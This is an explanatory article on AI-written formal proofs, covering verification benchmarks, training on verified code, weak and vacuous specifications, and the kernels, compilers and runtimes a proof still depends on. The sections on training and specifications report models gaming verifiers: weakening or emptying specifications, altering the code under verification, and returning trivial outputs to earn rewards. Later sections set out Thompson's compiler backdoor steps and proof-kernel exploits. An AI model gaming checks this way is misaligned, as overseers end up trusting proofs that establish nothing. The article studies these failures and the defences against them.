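Their verifier, VeriFast, uses separation logic, an extension of ordinary logic for programs that link blocks of memory together. In separation logic, a statement that a list node's `next` field contains y also means that the function has sole ownership of that field. If a function owns two fields separately, they must be in different places in memory, so changing one can't affect the other. This makes it possible to prove, for example, that a list has no loops.

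It also creates work. A list can have any length, so its definition refers to itself: a list is either empty or a node followed by a list. VeriFast can't reliably decide when to unfold such a definition, so the programmer has to write "open" to replace "list" with its definition and "close" to reverse that. The appending function also needs a loop invariant that divides the list into the nodes already passed, the current node and the rest, and a separate lemma proving that two list segments joined end to end form one list.

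The researchers first compared eight ways of prompting and ten models on 45 functions, which they wrote themselves so that no model could have seen the answers in training. They then ran the best prompt with the three best models on all 303 functions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and the models did better when the input included formal preconditions and postconditions. About 91 per cent of the outputs left the behaviour of the source code unchanged. In the rest, the model had altered the program it was supposed to verify, so a pass from VeriFast would have applied to different code.

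The researchers repaired a sample of 50 failing functions by hand and recorded every error. They attribute 94 per cent of the errors, such as wrong syntax or a missing "open", to poor knowledge of separation-logic verifiers, and few to faulty general reasoning.

Several differences could explain the gap between 31.4 per cent and Anthropic's results:

- **The task.** VeriFast had to establish what each function does to its data structures, and most of Anthropic's proofs only had to exclude crashes. On the other hand, Anthropic's programs were far larger than the VeriFast examples, which averaged 43 lines of source code.
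- **The tool.** Few people use VeriFast, so models have seen few examples of its annotations. Rocq has a much longer public record of proofs.
- **The procedure.** Each model in the VeriFast study produced an output from a prompt, and the researchers recorded whether it passed. An agent that could read the error messages and try again might have corrected many of the syntax mistakes.
- **The model.** Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and models have improved considerably since then.

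No experiment separates these factors, but the error analysis suggests the tool and the procedure account for much of the difference. The comparison at least shows that a success rate measured with one verifier doesn't carry over to another.

### Benchmark scores and tree search

Yao's May 2026 thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gives a better idea of how much the procedure matters. The models had to write both the programs and the proofs for 423 Lean specifications from the vericoding benchmark.

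Yao first tested newer models with the benchmark's original procedure, in which the model receives error messages and tries again. With extended reasoning switched off, closed American models scored about the same as their predecessors. He then ran the models as agents that could also search mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. Scores rose sharply and kept rising with the number of calls to the model. With up to 50 calls per problem, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 per cent of the 423 problems. Stronger models have appeared since, so the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the best systems, and Yao calls for harder ones drawn from modern code.

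He also tested whether several partial attempts are better than one long one. In a tree search, a parent model directs several subagents and decides which lines of work to continue. Yao built two versions:

- The state-based search branches from partial proofs. A new subagent receives the proof as it stands, with gaps to fill.
- The context-based search branches from a subagent's whole context, which is everything it has read and written so far, including the attempts that failed.

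The context-based search solved more of the medium-difficulty problems than the single agent did, and used fewer tokens. The single agent still did better on the hardest problems, where long uninterrupted work mattered most. So a search tree is mainly useful for solving medium-difficulty problems with fewer tokens, and doesn't yet let the models solve harder ones.

### Training on verified solutions

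The same loop can produce training data. Models have few verified programs to learn from, but a verifier can confirm new ones without human help. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier for self-play, in which a system generates its own exercises and learns from its solutions.

In their method, PSV, one model (the proposer) writes specifications and another (the solver) tries to write Rust programs that meet them, including the annotations Verus needs. Verus checks each attempt. If the solver makes $k$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them pass, the pass rate $c/k$ determines whether the problem counts as easy, medium, hard or impossible. The proposer sees examples with these labels and writes new problems at a requested level. The researchers then train the solver on the accepted solutions, at most one per problem, and start the next round.

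In self-play with unit tests, if a wrong program passes its tests, the solver trains on it, gets better at passing tests without solving the problem, and carries the error into later rounds. Verus prevents this by rejecting any program it can't verify, including some correct ones. The solver therefore trains only on successes and isn't penalised for failures.

The experiments started from 274 problems and used a small model with 3 billion parameters. The main one took about 24 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. The baselines are AlphaVerus, which only prompts a model with examples, and fine-tuning on verified solutions without generating new problems.

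| Setting and test set | AlphaVerus | Fine-tuning only | PSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test set, MBPP | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| New test set, HumanEval | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| Self-play starting from the test problems, Dafny2Verus | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
| Self-play starting from the test problems, MBPP | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| Self-play starting from the test problems, HumanEval | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |

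Wilf and colleagues report an improvement of up to 9.6 times, based on a score of 36.8 on MBPP against 3.8 for fine-tuning alone. But 3.8 is a very low baseline, because fine-tuning alone had made the model worse than AlphaVerus in that setting. The improvement over AlphaVerus is 5.7 times. The first two rows are a fairer test, because the solver hadn't practised on those specifications, and there it scored 1.5 to 2.3 times as high as fine-tuning alone. The absolute scores are low by current standards, as expected for such a small model. The useful result is that the solver improved without training on any human-written solutions.

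The quality of the exercises remains a weak point. A filter checks that each proposed specification is well formed, but the specification can still be trivial, and its proof may be vacuous.

### When the model has to find the statement as well

The vericoding benchmark supplies the specification, and PSV's proposer can invent any specification. Existing software usually has no specification, and usually one can't simply be invented, because the code must respect rules that are implicit. Someone has to work out those rules before proving anything.

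Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of older programs with 21 known logic bugs, each of which violates some invariant. In one method, the model wrote informal correctness proofs, without a proof assistant to check them. A bug counted as found only if the model supplied an input on which the faulty and corrected versions behaved differently.

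The informal proofs uncovered 8 of the 21 bugs when the researchers supplied only the source code, and all 21 when they also supplied the invariant. Ordinary code review by an agent found 11 bugs without the invariant and 20 with it. Fuzzing with help from a model found none without the invariant and one with it.

Some of these successes may come from memory. When Anthropic asked models about the bugs without showing them any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs public by 2024. But memory doesn't easily explain the increase from 8 to 21, since the bugs were the same in both settings. An invariant that a known bug violates is a strong hint about where to look, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much a specification would help with code whose bugs nobody knows. Still, for this model, identifying the right statement seems to have been harder than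 reasoning about it. Crash freedom avoids this problem because the statement is nearly the same for every program, which helps explain why Anthropic and Theorem could apply it to so many libraries.

### Keeping proofs valid as code changes

Software changes constantly, and a proof applies only to the version it was written for. If each update required months of new proof work, verified code would soon fall behind on features and security fixes. Inc. Russia reports that Apple, which has verified a cryptographic library, must update it cautiously because the audits take so long.

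The amount of repair depends on the change and on the kind of proof. Suppose a programmer rewrites the copying routine to work from the end of the packet:

    if n ≤ 64 then
        i := n
        while i > 0 do
            i := i - 1
            buf[i] := pkt[i]

For memory safety, the old invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 64 still works. The tool computes new verification conditions and the solver proves them automatically. But if the specification also requires a correct copy, the old invariant fails. It included the condition that the first i bytes already match, which is now false when the loop starts, because i equals n and the routine hasn't copied anything yet. The repaired invariant is that bytes i to n − 1 match. This holds trivially at the start, each pass extends it by one byte, and at i = 0 it covers the whole packet.

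A model in a loop is well suited to this kind of repair. The error message identifies the condition that failed, the old proof shows the general idea, and the proof checker rejects a wrong repair. Claude's new proofs for the libraries it had corrected are the largest example so far, although a bug fix is often a small change.

Proofs can also break when the code stays the same. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes a proof about memory operations that he wrote seven years earlier in SPARK, a language for verified software. The code is still correct, but the latest version of the prover searches differently and can no longer complete the proof. Ochem knew how to repair it: run the prover, find the checks that fail, allow more time, and add intermediate assertions where necessary. He expected this to take several days and kept postponing it, until he gave the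 code and his original explanation to an AI agent. Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, so he has an interest in showing that their proofs are easy to maintain.

A proof about machine code can also stop applying when the compiler is updated, because the new version may choose different instructions for the same source. For a binary with 600,000 lines of proof, repair by hand would be impractical. The owner would need a model that can redo the proof for each release at an affordable price, and fast enough not to delay urgent security fixes.

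## How can code pass the verifier and still be unsafe?

When an update breaks a proof, a model can get the verifier to accept the program again either by repairing the proof or by weakening the specification. The verifier reports success either way, because it only checks the program against the specification it receives. A verifier that works perfectly can therefore accept an unsafe program if the specification is empty, too weak or wrong.

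### Three specifications that prove too little

The simplest empty specification has a postcondition that is always true. In Dafny, `ensures` introduces a postcondition and `requires` a precondition. This method should return the largest number in a list:

    method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
        ensures true
    {
        m := 0;
    }

Every result satisfies "true", so Dafny accepts a method that always returns 0.

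Contradictory preconditions make anything provable. Suppose a routine writes to position n of the 64-byte buffer from the earlier example, and its preconditions are n > 64 and n < 10. The verification condition is

$$n > 64 \,\wedge\, n < 10 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le n < 64$$

No n satisfies the left-hand side, so the implication is true whatever the right-hand side is. The verifier would therefore accept even the postcondition 1 = 2. Unverified code can still call the routine with any n.

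Contradictions are often harder to see. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) quotes a case in which an AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately wrong claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The system declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the assumption is impossible and the false claim has a valid proof.

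The third example is a sorting method whose specification requires only that the output be in order:

    method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
        ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
    {
        b := [];
    }

If the specification for a sorting method requires only that the output be in order, a method that always returns the empty list passes. If the specification also requires the output to be as long as the input, a method that returns a list of zeros of that length passes. If it also requires the same values to occur in both lists, a method can still turn [3, 1, 1] into [1, 3, 3]. The specification is right only when it also requires each value to occur the same number of times in both lists.

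The proofs in the first two examples are **vacuous**, meaning they are valid but establish nothing useful about what the program does. The sorting proof does establish something useful, but not enough.

Weak specifications seem to be much more common than empty ones. In *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), several older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote specifications and proofs for Rust programs. Of the 7,081 assessable results that Verus accepted, only 104 had a provably empty specification. But only 42.3 per cent passed all three checks, which looked for emptiness, tried sample inputs and outputs, and compared the specification with a reference. The flagged results aren't all wrong. For 55 per cent of them, the only evidence against the specification was that Verus had failed to prove that it matched the reference.

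### What an acceptance rate measures

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that papers on AI-written proofs often report one "verified" percentage where they should report three. They call the three places where verification can fail "surfaces":

- **Acceptance:** does the verifier accept the program?
- **Binding:** does the proof refer to the specification at all?
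- **Fidelity:** does the specification capture what the user asked for?

To show that a verifier can accept a program that isn't bound to its specification, one study reproduced an existing pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and then translates it into Python. The study drew ten samples from Claude Opus 4.7 for each problem in three sets of programming exercises. A program counted as bound if at least one of its postconditions named a predicate or function defined in the specification.

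| Problem set | Samples | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted samples with any postcondition | Accepted samples with a bound proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

Dafny accepted 1,625 programs on HumanEval, but only about 31 had a proof tied to the specification. Nearly 95 per cent had no postcondition.

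The prompt is a likely cause. Vempaty and colleagues copied the original pipeline's worked example, which has no postcondition and puts its tests in `expect` statements. During verification, Dafny assumes that these statements hold, and it checks them only when the program runs. Claude may have imitated the example, so the result doesn't show that it avoids writing postconditions when asked for them. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric, not the pipeline.

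The result also doesn't show that the code was wrong. The binding check is syntactic, so it looks for names and ignores meaning. A useful postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` fails the check if it names nothing from the specification, while a predicate defined as "true" passes. On HumanEval, 94.2 per cent of the accepted programs without a postcondition passed the ordinary tests, compared with 80.2 per cent of the 86 programs that had one. Most of the unbound programs were therefore probably right, even though Dafny hadn't proved it. The difference doesn't show that postconditions make code worse, because the two groups may differ in difficulty.

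The researchers then tested whether binding ensures fidelity. Their pipeline, VCG, rejects every unbound proof. On MBPP-Rust, a set of basic Rust exercises, it produced 1,080 fully verified programs, of which 124 (11.48 per cent) failed tests that the pipeline had not seen. On VeriContest, a set of harder problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.82 per cent) failed. Weak specifications could explain some failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust, the surrounding code or the tests.

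Vempaty and colleagues also checked the specifications of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests. They compared the preconditions with the intended ones and ran the postconditions on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 programs, or 40.7 per cent, passed these checks. So in most cases where the code appeared to be right, the specification was still faulty, and a program that did something else could also have met it.

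### When one model writes the code and the specification

If one model misreads a request, it can put the same mistake into the program and the specification, and the verifier will accept the program because the two match. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested how much it matters that the program and specification are written from independent readings, using entry criteria for clinical trials, such as age limits. One AI agent wrote the criteria as a Dafny predicate, and another wrote a method that had to match it. When both agents received the same list of extracted facts, 50 of 52 methods passed at the first attempt. When each agent read the original text separately, with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, 59.3 per cent of 91 methods passed, and in 26.4 per cent of cases the agents had extracted contradictory limits.

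The high pass rate with shared facts is therefore weak evidence that the facts were right. The drop overstates how unreliably the model reads, though, because Maji told one agent to read literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant. Two readings that agree can also both be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake twice.

A model that controls the specification can also make its own task easier. Wang and colleagues compared two procedures that both used GPT-4o. The verifier accepted 77.0 per cent of AutoVerus's programs and 73.4 per cent of StarVerus's, but 12.6 per cent of AutoVerus's postconditions were provably always true, compared with 0.4 per cent of StarVerus's. Such postconditions place no requirement on the code, so the procedure with the higher acceptance rate was also the one that more often proved nothing about its programs. Access to the code may make this worse,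 as it seems to have done in Moon and Varshney's experiment, where a model left the list of tool calls empty.

### What training on acceptance rewards

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. If the model is rewarded when a verifier accepts its code and is allowed to write the specification, it can easily earn the reward by weakening the specification.

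Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, observed this directly. They trained small models to add Dafny specifications to existing code, first with a reward for correct syntax and successful verification. They also measured how often a new specification, with precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$, was at least as strong as a reference specification $(P_0, Q_0)$:

$$P_0 \Rightarrow P \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_0 \Rightarrow (Q \Rightarrow Q_0)$$

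The new specification must allow every input that the reference specification allows, and it must guarantee at least as much for those inputs. During training, the share of outputs that passed the verifier rose, but the share that met this standard kept falling because the model had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove. When the researchers added a reward for meeting the standard, the decline stopped, though the verifier accepted slightly fewer outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications, so the standard may be low in places.

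Freezing the specification stops a model from changing it, but doesn't help if the specification is already weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that had to write Dafny programs for given specifications and received no reward if it changed them. Its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 (out of 1). In one of those problems, "Cowbell Packing", the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and the trained model returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. That program is correct, but the model didn't learn to solve the problem. This evidence comes from five problems whose outputs the researcher inspected, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. Before the next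 round of training, an AI model rated all 2,334 available tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and a filter based on the ratings kept only 1,149.

A better reward can at least score tampering below an honest attempt. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare each submitted specification with the original and search the proof for unproved assumptions. A complete proof with the specification intact scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores below 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2. With this reward, the model's success rate on held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a set of Dafny programs, rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. On real software issues, the share of repairs that passed the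 projects' own withheld tests rose from 59.6 to 72.5 per cent, which suggests that the model was learning more than how to satisfy the verifier.

### Specifications from people and from fixed libraries

One remedy is for people to write the specification, or at least review it, but this is slow. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs.

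People also overlook weaknesses in specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 218 specifications that human annotators had labelled as strong (allowing exactly one output for each input) or weak. Twenty labels were wrong, and in 19 of those cases the annotators had called a weak specification strong. Experts also leave gaps in the specifications they write. IronFleet, a verified distributed system, was supposed to carry out each request exactly once, and its code did, but its specification didn't require it. Researchers used a small patch to disable the removal of duplicate requests, and the patched code still passed verification.

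A weak specification can also look thorough. *DafnyCert* includes one for a method that counts the rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too high. It has four preconditions, which cover the order of the rungs and the size of the step, but its only postcondition is that the result isn't negative. A reviewer who skims the specification may not notice that it doesn't require the count to be correct.

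Many programs can share a fixed policy library, so the library needs careful review only once. Proof-carrying code works this way, and so does Kamran and colleagues' design for code completions. But the library can't specify how a general policy applies to a particular program, such as that reading a document counts as a tool call.

### Testing the specification

Mutation testing inserts bugs into a program without changing its specification. If the proof still succeeds after a bug is inserted, the specification doesn't exclude that bug. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes doing this by hand with 32 faulty versions of one program. *MutDafny* (2025) generates faulty versions of Dafny programs automatically. *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses real bugs instead, requiring its specifications to reject the code from before a bug was fixed and accept the project's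 own fix. The specifications in its main collection rejected all 1,709 of the old, faulty versions.

Some mutants verify because the change doesn't affect the output, so Silva and colleagues also look for an input on which the original and the mutant return different results. For the ladder method, they replaced the whole body with "return 0". With one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0, yet both verify. These results are a certificate, which anyone can check, that the specification is weak. The team's tool found such certificates for 3,055 of 3,323 weak specifications.

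To prove that a specification is strong, they use a version of the two-copy trick for noninterference. A small program calls the method twice with the same input, and Dafny must prove that the outputs are equal. Dafny checks the calls using only the method's specification, so a successful proof means that the specification allows just one output for each input. The sorting specification above would fail, because it allows any ordered list.

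A strong specification can still be wrong. One that requires descending order when the user wanted ascending order allows exactly one output, and it would reject any mutant that returned something else. Conversely, a specification that allows several outputs may be right, for example if the user will accept any route between two cities. Mutation scores can also be misleading. In *Spec-Harness* (2026), the empty postcondition "true" scores 0.09 instead of 0 because one mutant failed a range check unrelated to the specification.

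Another approach is to test the specification on examples. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) turns specifications into programs that check concrete cases. A good specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and rejects all others. Suppose the task is to find the position of the first 20 in the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from 0. The right answer is 1, but a specification that only requires the list to contain 20 at the returned position also accepts 3.

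The researchers gave six models 581 tasks from the programming site Codeforces. The tests included "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the tasks, and the other leading models did so for between 51.1 and 57.8 per cent. Another model asked to judge the specifications was less reliable than the tests, missing 26 per cent of the failures they caught.

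Like all tests, these cover only the chosen cases. Wang and colleagues measured how many errors the tests miss by altering correct specifications in known ways. The tests caught 391 of 394 preconditions that excluded too many inputs, but only 334 of 415 (about 80%) postconditions that guaranteed too little. The sorting example has this second kind of error.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) tests a specification by having the verifier try to prove the expected output from the specification alone. For the input [3, 1, 2], "the output is in order" doesn't imply that the output is [1, 2, 3], so the proof fails and shows that the specification is too weak. Nobody has to guess a wrong output to find the gap, but each test still covers only one input.

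### Comparison with a reference program

If a trusted program for the task already exists, we can prove that the new program gives the same output as the trusted one for every input. For example, we could prove that a fast sorting routine always gives the same output as a slow, simple one. Nobody then has to remember to require that the output contain the same elements as the input, because the simple routine already keeps them.

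This method copies the reference's mistakes into the new program, and it can't be used for a task nobody has programmed before. It also fails if the reference describes the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a published protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Running the model and the real program on the same inputs can catch some of these mismatches but can't prove there are none.

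Reference specifications need checking too. Wang and colleagues screened the 762 references in their study, examined 61 suspicious ones and found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one defective reference, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed comparison with it were equivalent to the repaired version.

### Why a narrow safety policy is easier to get right

A full specification has to describe everything the program should do, and each program needs its own. In the software issues that Ma and colleagues used, the median specification had 117 lines. The network policy from earlier is a single formula that can apply to thousands of programs, so experts can justify spending weeks on it. The policy also doesn't have to determine a program's output. It only has to rule out unlisted connections, so allowing wrong answers isn't a fault in it, as it is in the sorting specification.

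Some safety properties don't depend on the model's specification. Ma and colleagues list array bounds and null references among the conditions that verifiers generate from the code itself. Even with the postcondition "true", the `Max` method can't pass verification if it reads beyond the end of the list. The same applies to the HumanEval programs without postconditions, so their proofs still had some value for someone concerned only with memory errors.

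This is an argument from simplicity, and none of the experiments above compared error rates for narrow policies and full specifications. The empty list of tool calls shows that even a one-line policy can be vacuous for a particular program. A model can also get unsafe code past the verifier's built-in conditions by writing a precondition that excludes the dangerous inputs, or all inputs. The recipient therefore has to set the permitted inputs as well as the policy. Anthropic's crash proofs covered every string up to a stated length, so the model had no precondition to choose.

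## What must still be trusted when the proof is right?

Even a valid proof of a narrow, well-chosen policy doesn't guarantee how the program will behave when it runs, because the proof is about a mathematical model of the program. The computer runs machine code produced by a compiler, and its processor and operating system may have faults of their own.

The zlib theorem from earlier, that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, is about lean-zip, a library written by an AI. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, that AI had no special training in theorem proving. The library is a useful example for these layers because researchers have found real faults in and around it.

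### The proof kernel

If the kernel accepts an invalid proof, the theorem may be false. The worst case is a proof of False, a statement that can never hold. Everything follows from False, so an author with such a proof can "prove" that any program meets any specification.

This happened to Lean in July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI help, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix within an hour. These dates come from the developers' postmortem, as quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

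The bug affected types defined by listing the ways to build their values, such as a tree defined as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. When the new type appears inside another type, as the tree does inside the list, the kernel translates the definition into a simpler one. If the containing type had a parameter that its own definition never used, the translation dropped it, so the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for it. According to the release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could exploit this to get any theorem accepted. The exploit worked even through comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs whose authors may be dishonest.

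An honest author was unlikely to run into this bug, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary source code checks those parameters itself. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, had found another kernel bug that was fixed a few days earlier. It mattered less because, as Lean (2026) points out, an exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel, where a malicious program already has more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted.

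### Checking with a second kernel

The main defence against kernel bugs is to check each proof with another kernel that somebody else wrote from scratch. The usual reason, given in Hindustan Times, is that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. If two kernels each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting a given proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of both accepting it would be 1 in a million.

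Lean's main external checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes it as an independent implementation that validates proofs exported from Lean. But Kumar's false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug. That version checked the place that the official kernel skipped, but it failed to verify a type name in another kind of expression, and the false proof put an expression of that kind in that place. The nanoda bug had been public for about a week, and Kumar can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

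In September, Lean (2026) announced fixes for three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. The table shows how the checkers fared. Lean4lean is a kernel written in Lean itself.

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| July: an unused parameter escaped checking | Not affected, but an old version had a second bug | Affected |
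| September: whether two terms counted as equal depended on earlier queries | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| September: a test answered "no" when it should have rejected the term | Accepted the same false proof | Believed not affected |
| September: a 32-bit counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Not affected | Not reported |

Lean4lean had the July bug because its handling of these types is a port of the official code. So a new kernel gives less protection if its author copies the design of the old one. The last fault was in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs need, and any kernel built on the same runtime could have the same fault. The September release also won't build with old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because their bugs could make Lean produce unsound results. A kernel of a few thousand lines therefore depends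 on a lot of other code.

Other proof assistants have had similar bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle, among many others. But kernel bugs are comparatively easy to recover from, because once the developers fix the kernel, everyone can recheck their old proofs, and proofs written in good faith will normally still pass.

### Language semantics and the compiler

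The lean-zip theorem is about Lean's semantics, the formal definitions of what each operation does. If the compiled code behaves differently from those definitions, the theorem does not apply to the program that actually runs.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes such a disagreement in a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole string. Such a bug would usually only make a program misbehave, but Lean's `native_decide` feature settles a statement by running compiled code and accepting the answer. Trail of Bits used ordinary evaluation to prove that the piece was empty and `native_decide` to prove that it wasn't, then used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

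The mismatch affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, but the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists every use of `native_decide` among a theorem's axioms, so a recipient who reads the list can reject proofs that use it.

Besides translating code, the Rust compiler rejects code that could misuse memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a project that tested Claude on 21 known logic bugs and also searched for unknown ones. According to Help Net Security, the search found several dozen type-safety issues in the Rust compiler. One allowed code written entirely in safe Rust to access memory that the program had already released, and the maintainers were still working on a patch when Anthropic published. An AI could exploit this flaw to write a program with a memory error that the compiler accepts as safe.

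### A compiler with a hidden back door

A compiler can also be wrong on purpose. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture. The attack has three steps:

1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a back door that accepts a secret password.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes.
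3. Compile this source, install the result as the official compiler, and restore the original source.

Anyone who now recompiles the clean compiler source gets another infected compiler, because the installed one puts both changes back. Neither the login program's source nor the compiler's shows anything wrong. In the same way, an infected compiler could add a back door to lean-zip, and a proof about the Lean source wouldn't detect it.

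One response is to verify the compiler. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the assembly code it generates behaves only as the C source allows, if the source has no undefined behaviour. A back door in the verified part of CompCert's source would make the proof fail. The proof seems to work in practice too. When Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs in 2011, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. However, an ordinary OCaml compiler compiles CompCert itself, so Thompson's attack could enter there.

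CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, closes this gap. Its developers proved the compiler correct in the proof assistant HOL4. They then ran the compiler on its own source inside the logic, so that HOL4's kernel checked each compilation step as an inference. This produced machine code and a theorem that the code implements the compiler correctly. No other compiler took part in the translation, so an infected one could not have inserted anything.

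But HOL4 is also a program, and some compiler produced it. If that compiler were infected, it could make HOL4's kernel accept a false theorem about CakeML. This attack is possible but much harder than the one on the login program, because the false theorem would have to go undetected through thousands of other proofs and any check with a different kernel.

Translation validation checks each output of a compiler instead of verifying the compiler itself. After each compilation, a separate tool tries to prove that the machine code does only what the source allows. If the compiler inserts a back door into the login program, the proof fails because nothing in the source corresponds to it. The seL4 developers used this method to connect their verified C code to the output of GCC, a widely used compiler. However, the tool may fail to prove that a translation is correct, even when it is, if the compiler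 has applied a complicated optimisation.

A proof about the machine code itself, like those for Necula and Lee's packet filters or Anthropic's RISC-V binaries, rules out any back door from Thompson's attack that would violate the policy. But a proof that a login program never crashes wouldn't rule out a secret password.

### The runtime library

Compiled Lean programs call a runtime library, written largely in C and C++, that reserves memory and reads files. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a researcher's test of lean-zip together with this library. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI model Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then told Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors. In nearly 106 million runs, it found two bugs, neither in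 the verified code.

The first was a buffer overflow in the runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes, because each array has a 24-byte header. In 64-bit arithmetic, the sum wraps around at $2^{64}$, so for the largest possible n it comes to

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \;\equiv\; 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read a file of almost any length into them. A 156-byte ZIP archive with a false size field could trigger this. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the bug, so it could also affect other Lean programs that let an outsider choose the size of a read.

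The second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorem covers. The parser requests as much memory as the archive's size field specifies, without checking the field, so an archive with a listed size of several exabytes crashes the program. The standard `unzip` tool first compares the field with the size of the file.

The verified code had no memory errors, which is impressive, but the main theorem probably isn't the reason. The fuzzers tested decompression mostly on malformed data, which the theorem doesn't cover. Lean's type system and its checks on array accesses apply to all inputs, and Claude also credited the type system in its own assessment of the code.

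Proof can reach this layer as well. CakeML's developers verified its garbage collector, the part of its runtime that recovers unused memory.

### The operating system, the processor and the physical machine

The lean-zip theorem assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stored there, but a faulty operating system could let another program change it. The seL4 kernel has a proof that covers this, but most programs run on larger operating systems that have no such proof.

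One weak point in Linux is the built-in verifier that checks eBPF programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025) explains that the verifier analyses every possible path through a program for memory safety, type safety and termination. A program it wrongly accepts may be able to overwrite any memory on the machine, including the data of a verified function. The search that found the Rust flaws also found more than 100 bugs in this verifier, Help Net Security reports. The model found them by writing informal correctness proofs of the verifier's code. Not all of these bugs are necessarily dangerous, since a bug can also make the verifier reject safe programs. Code review in the same project found a flaw in macOS that could give a local user full control of the machine.

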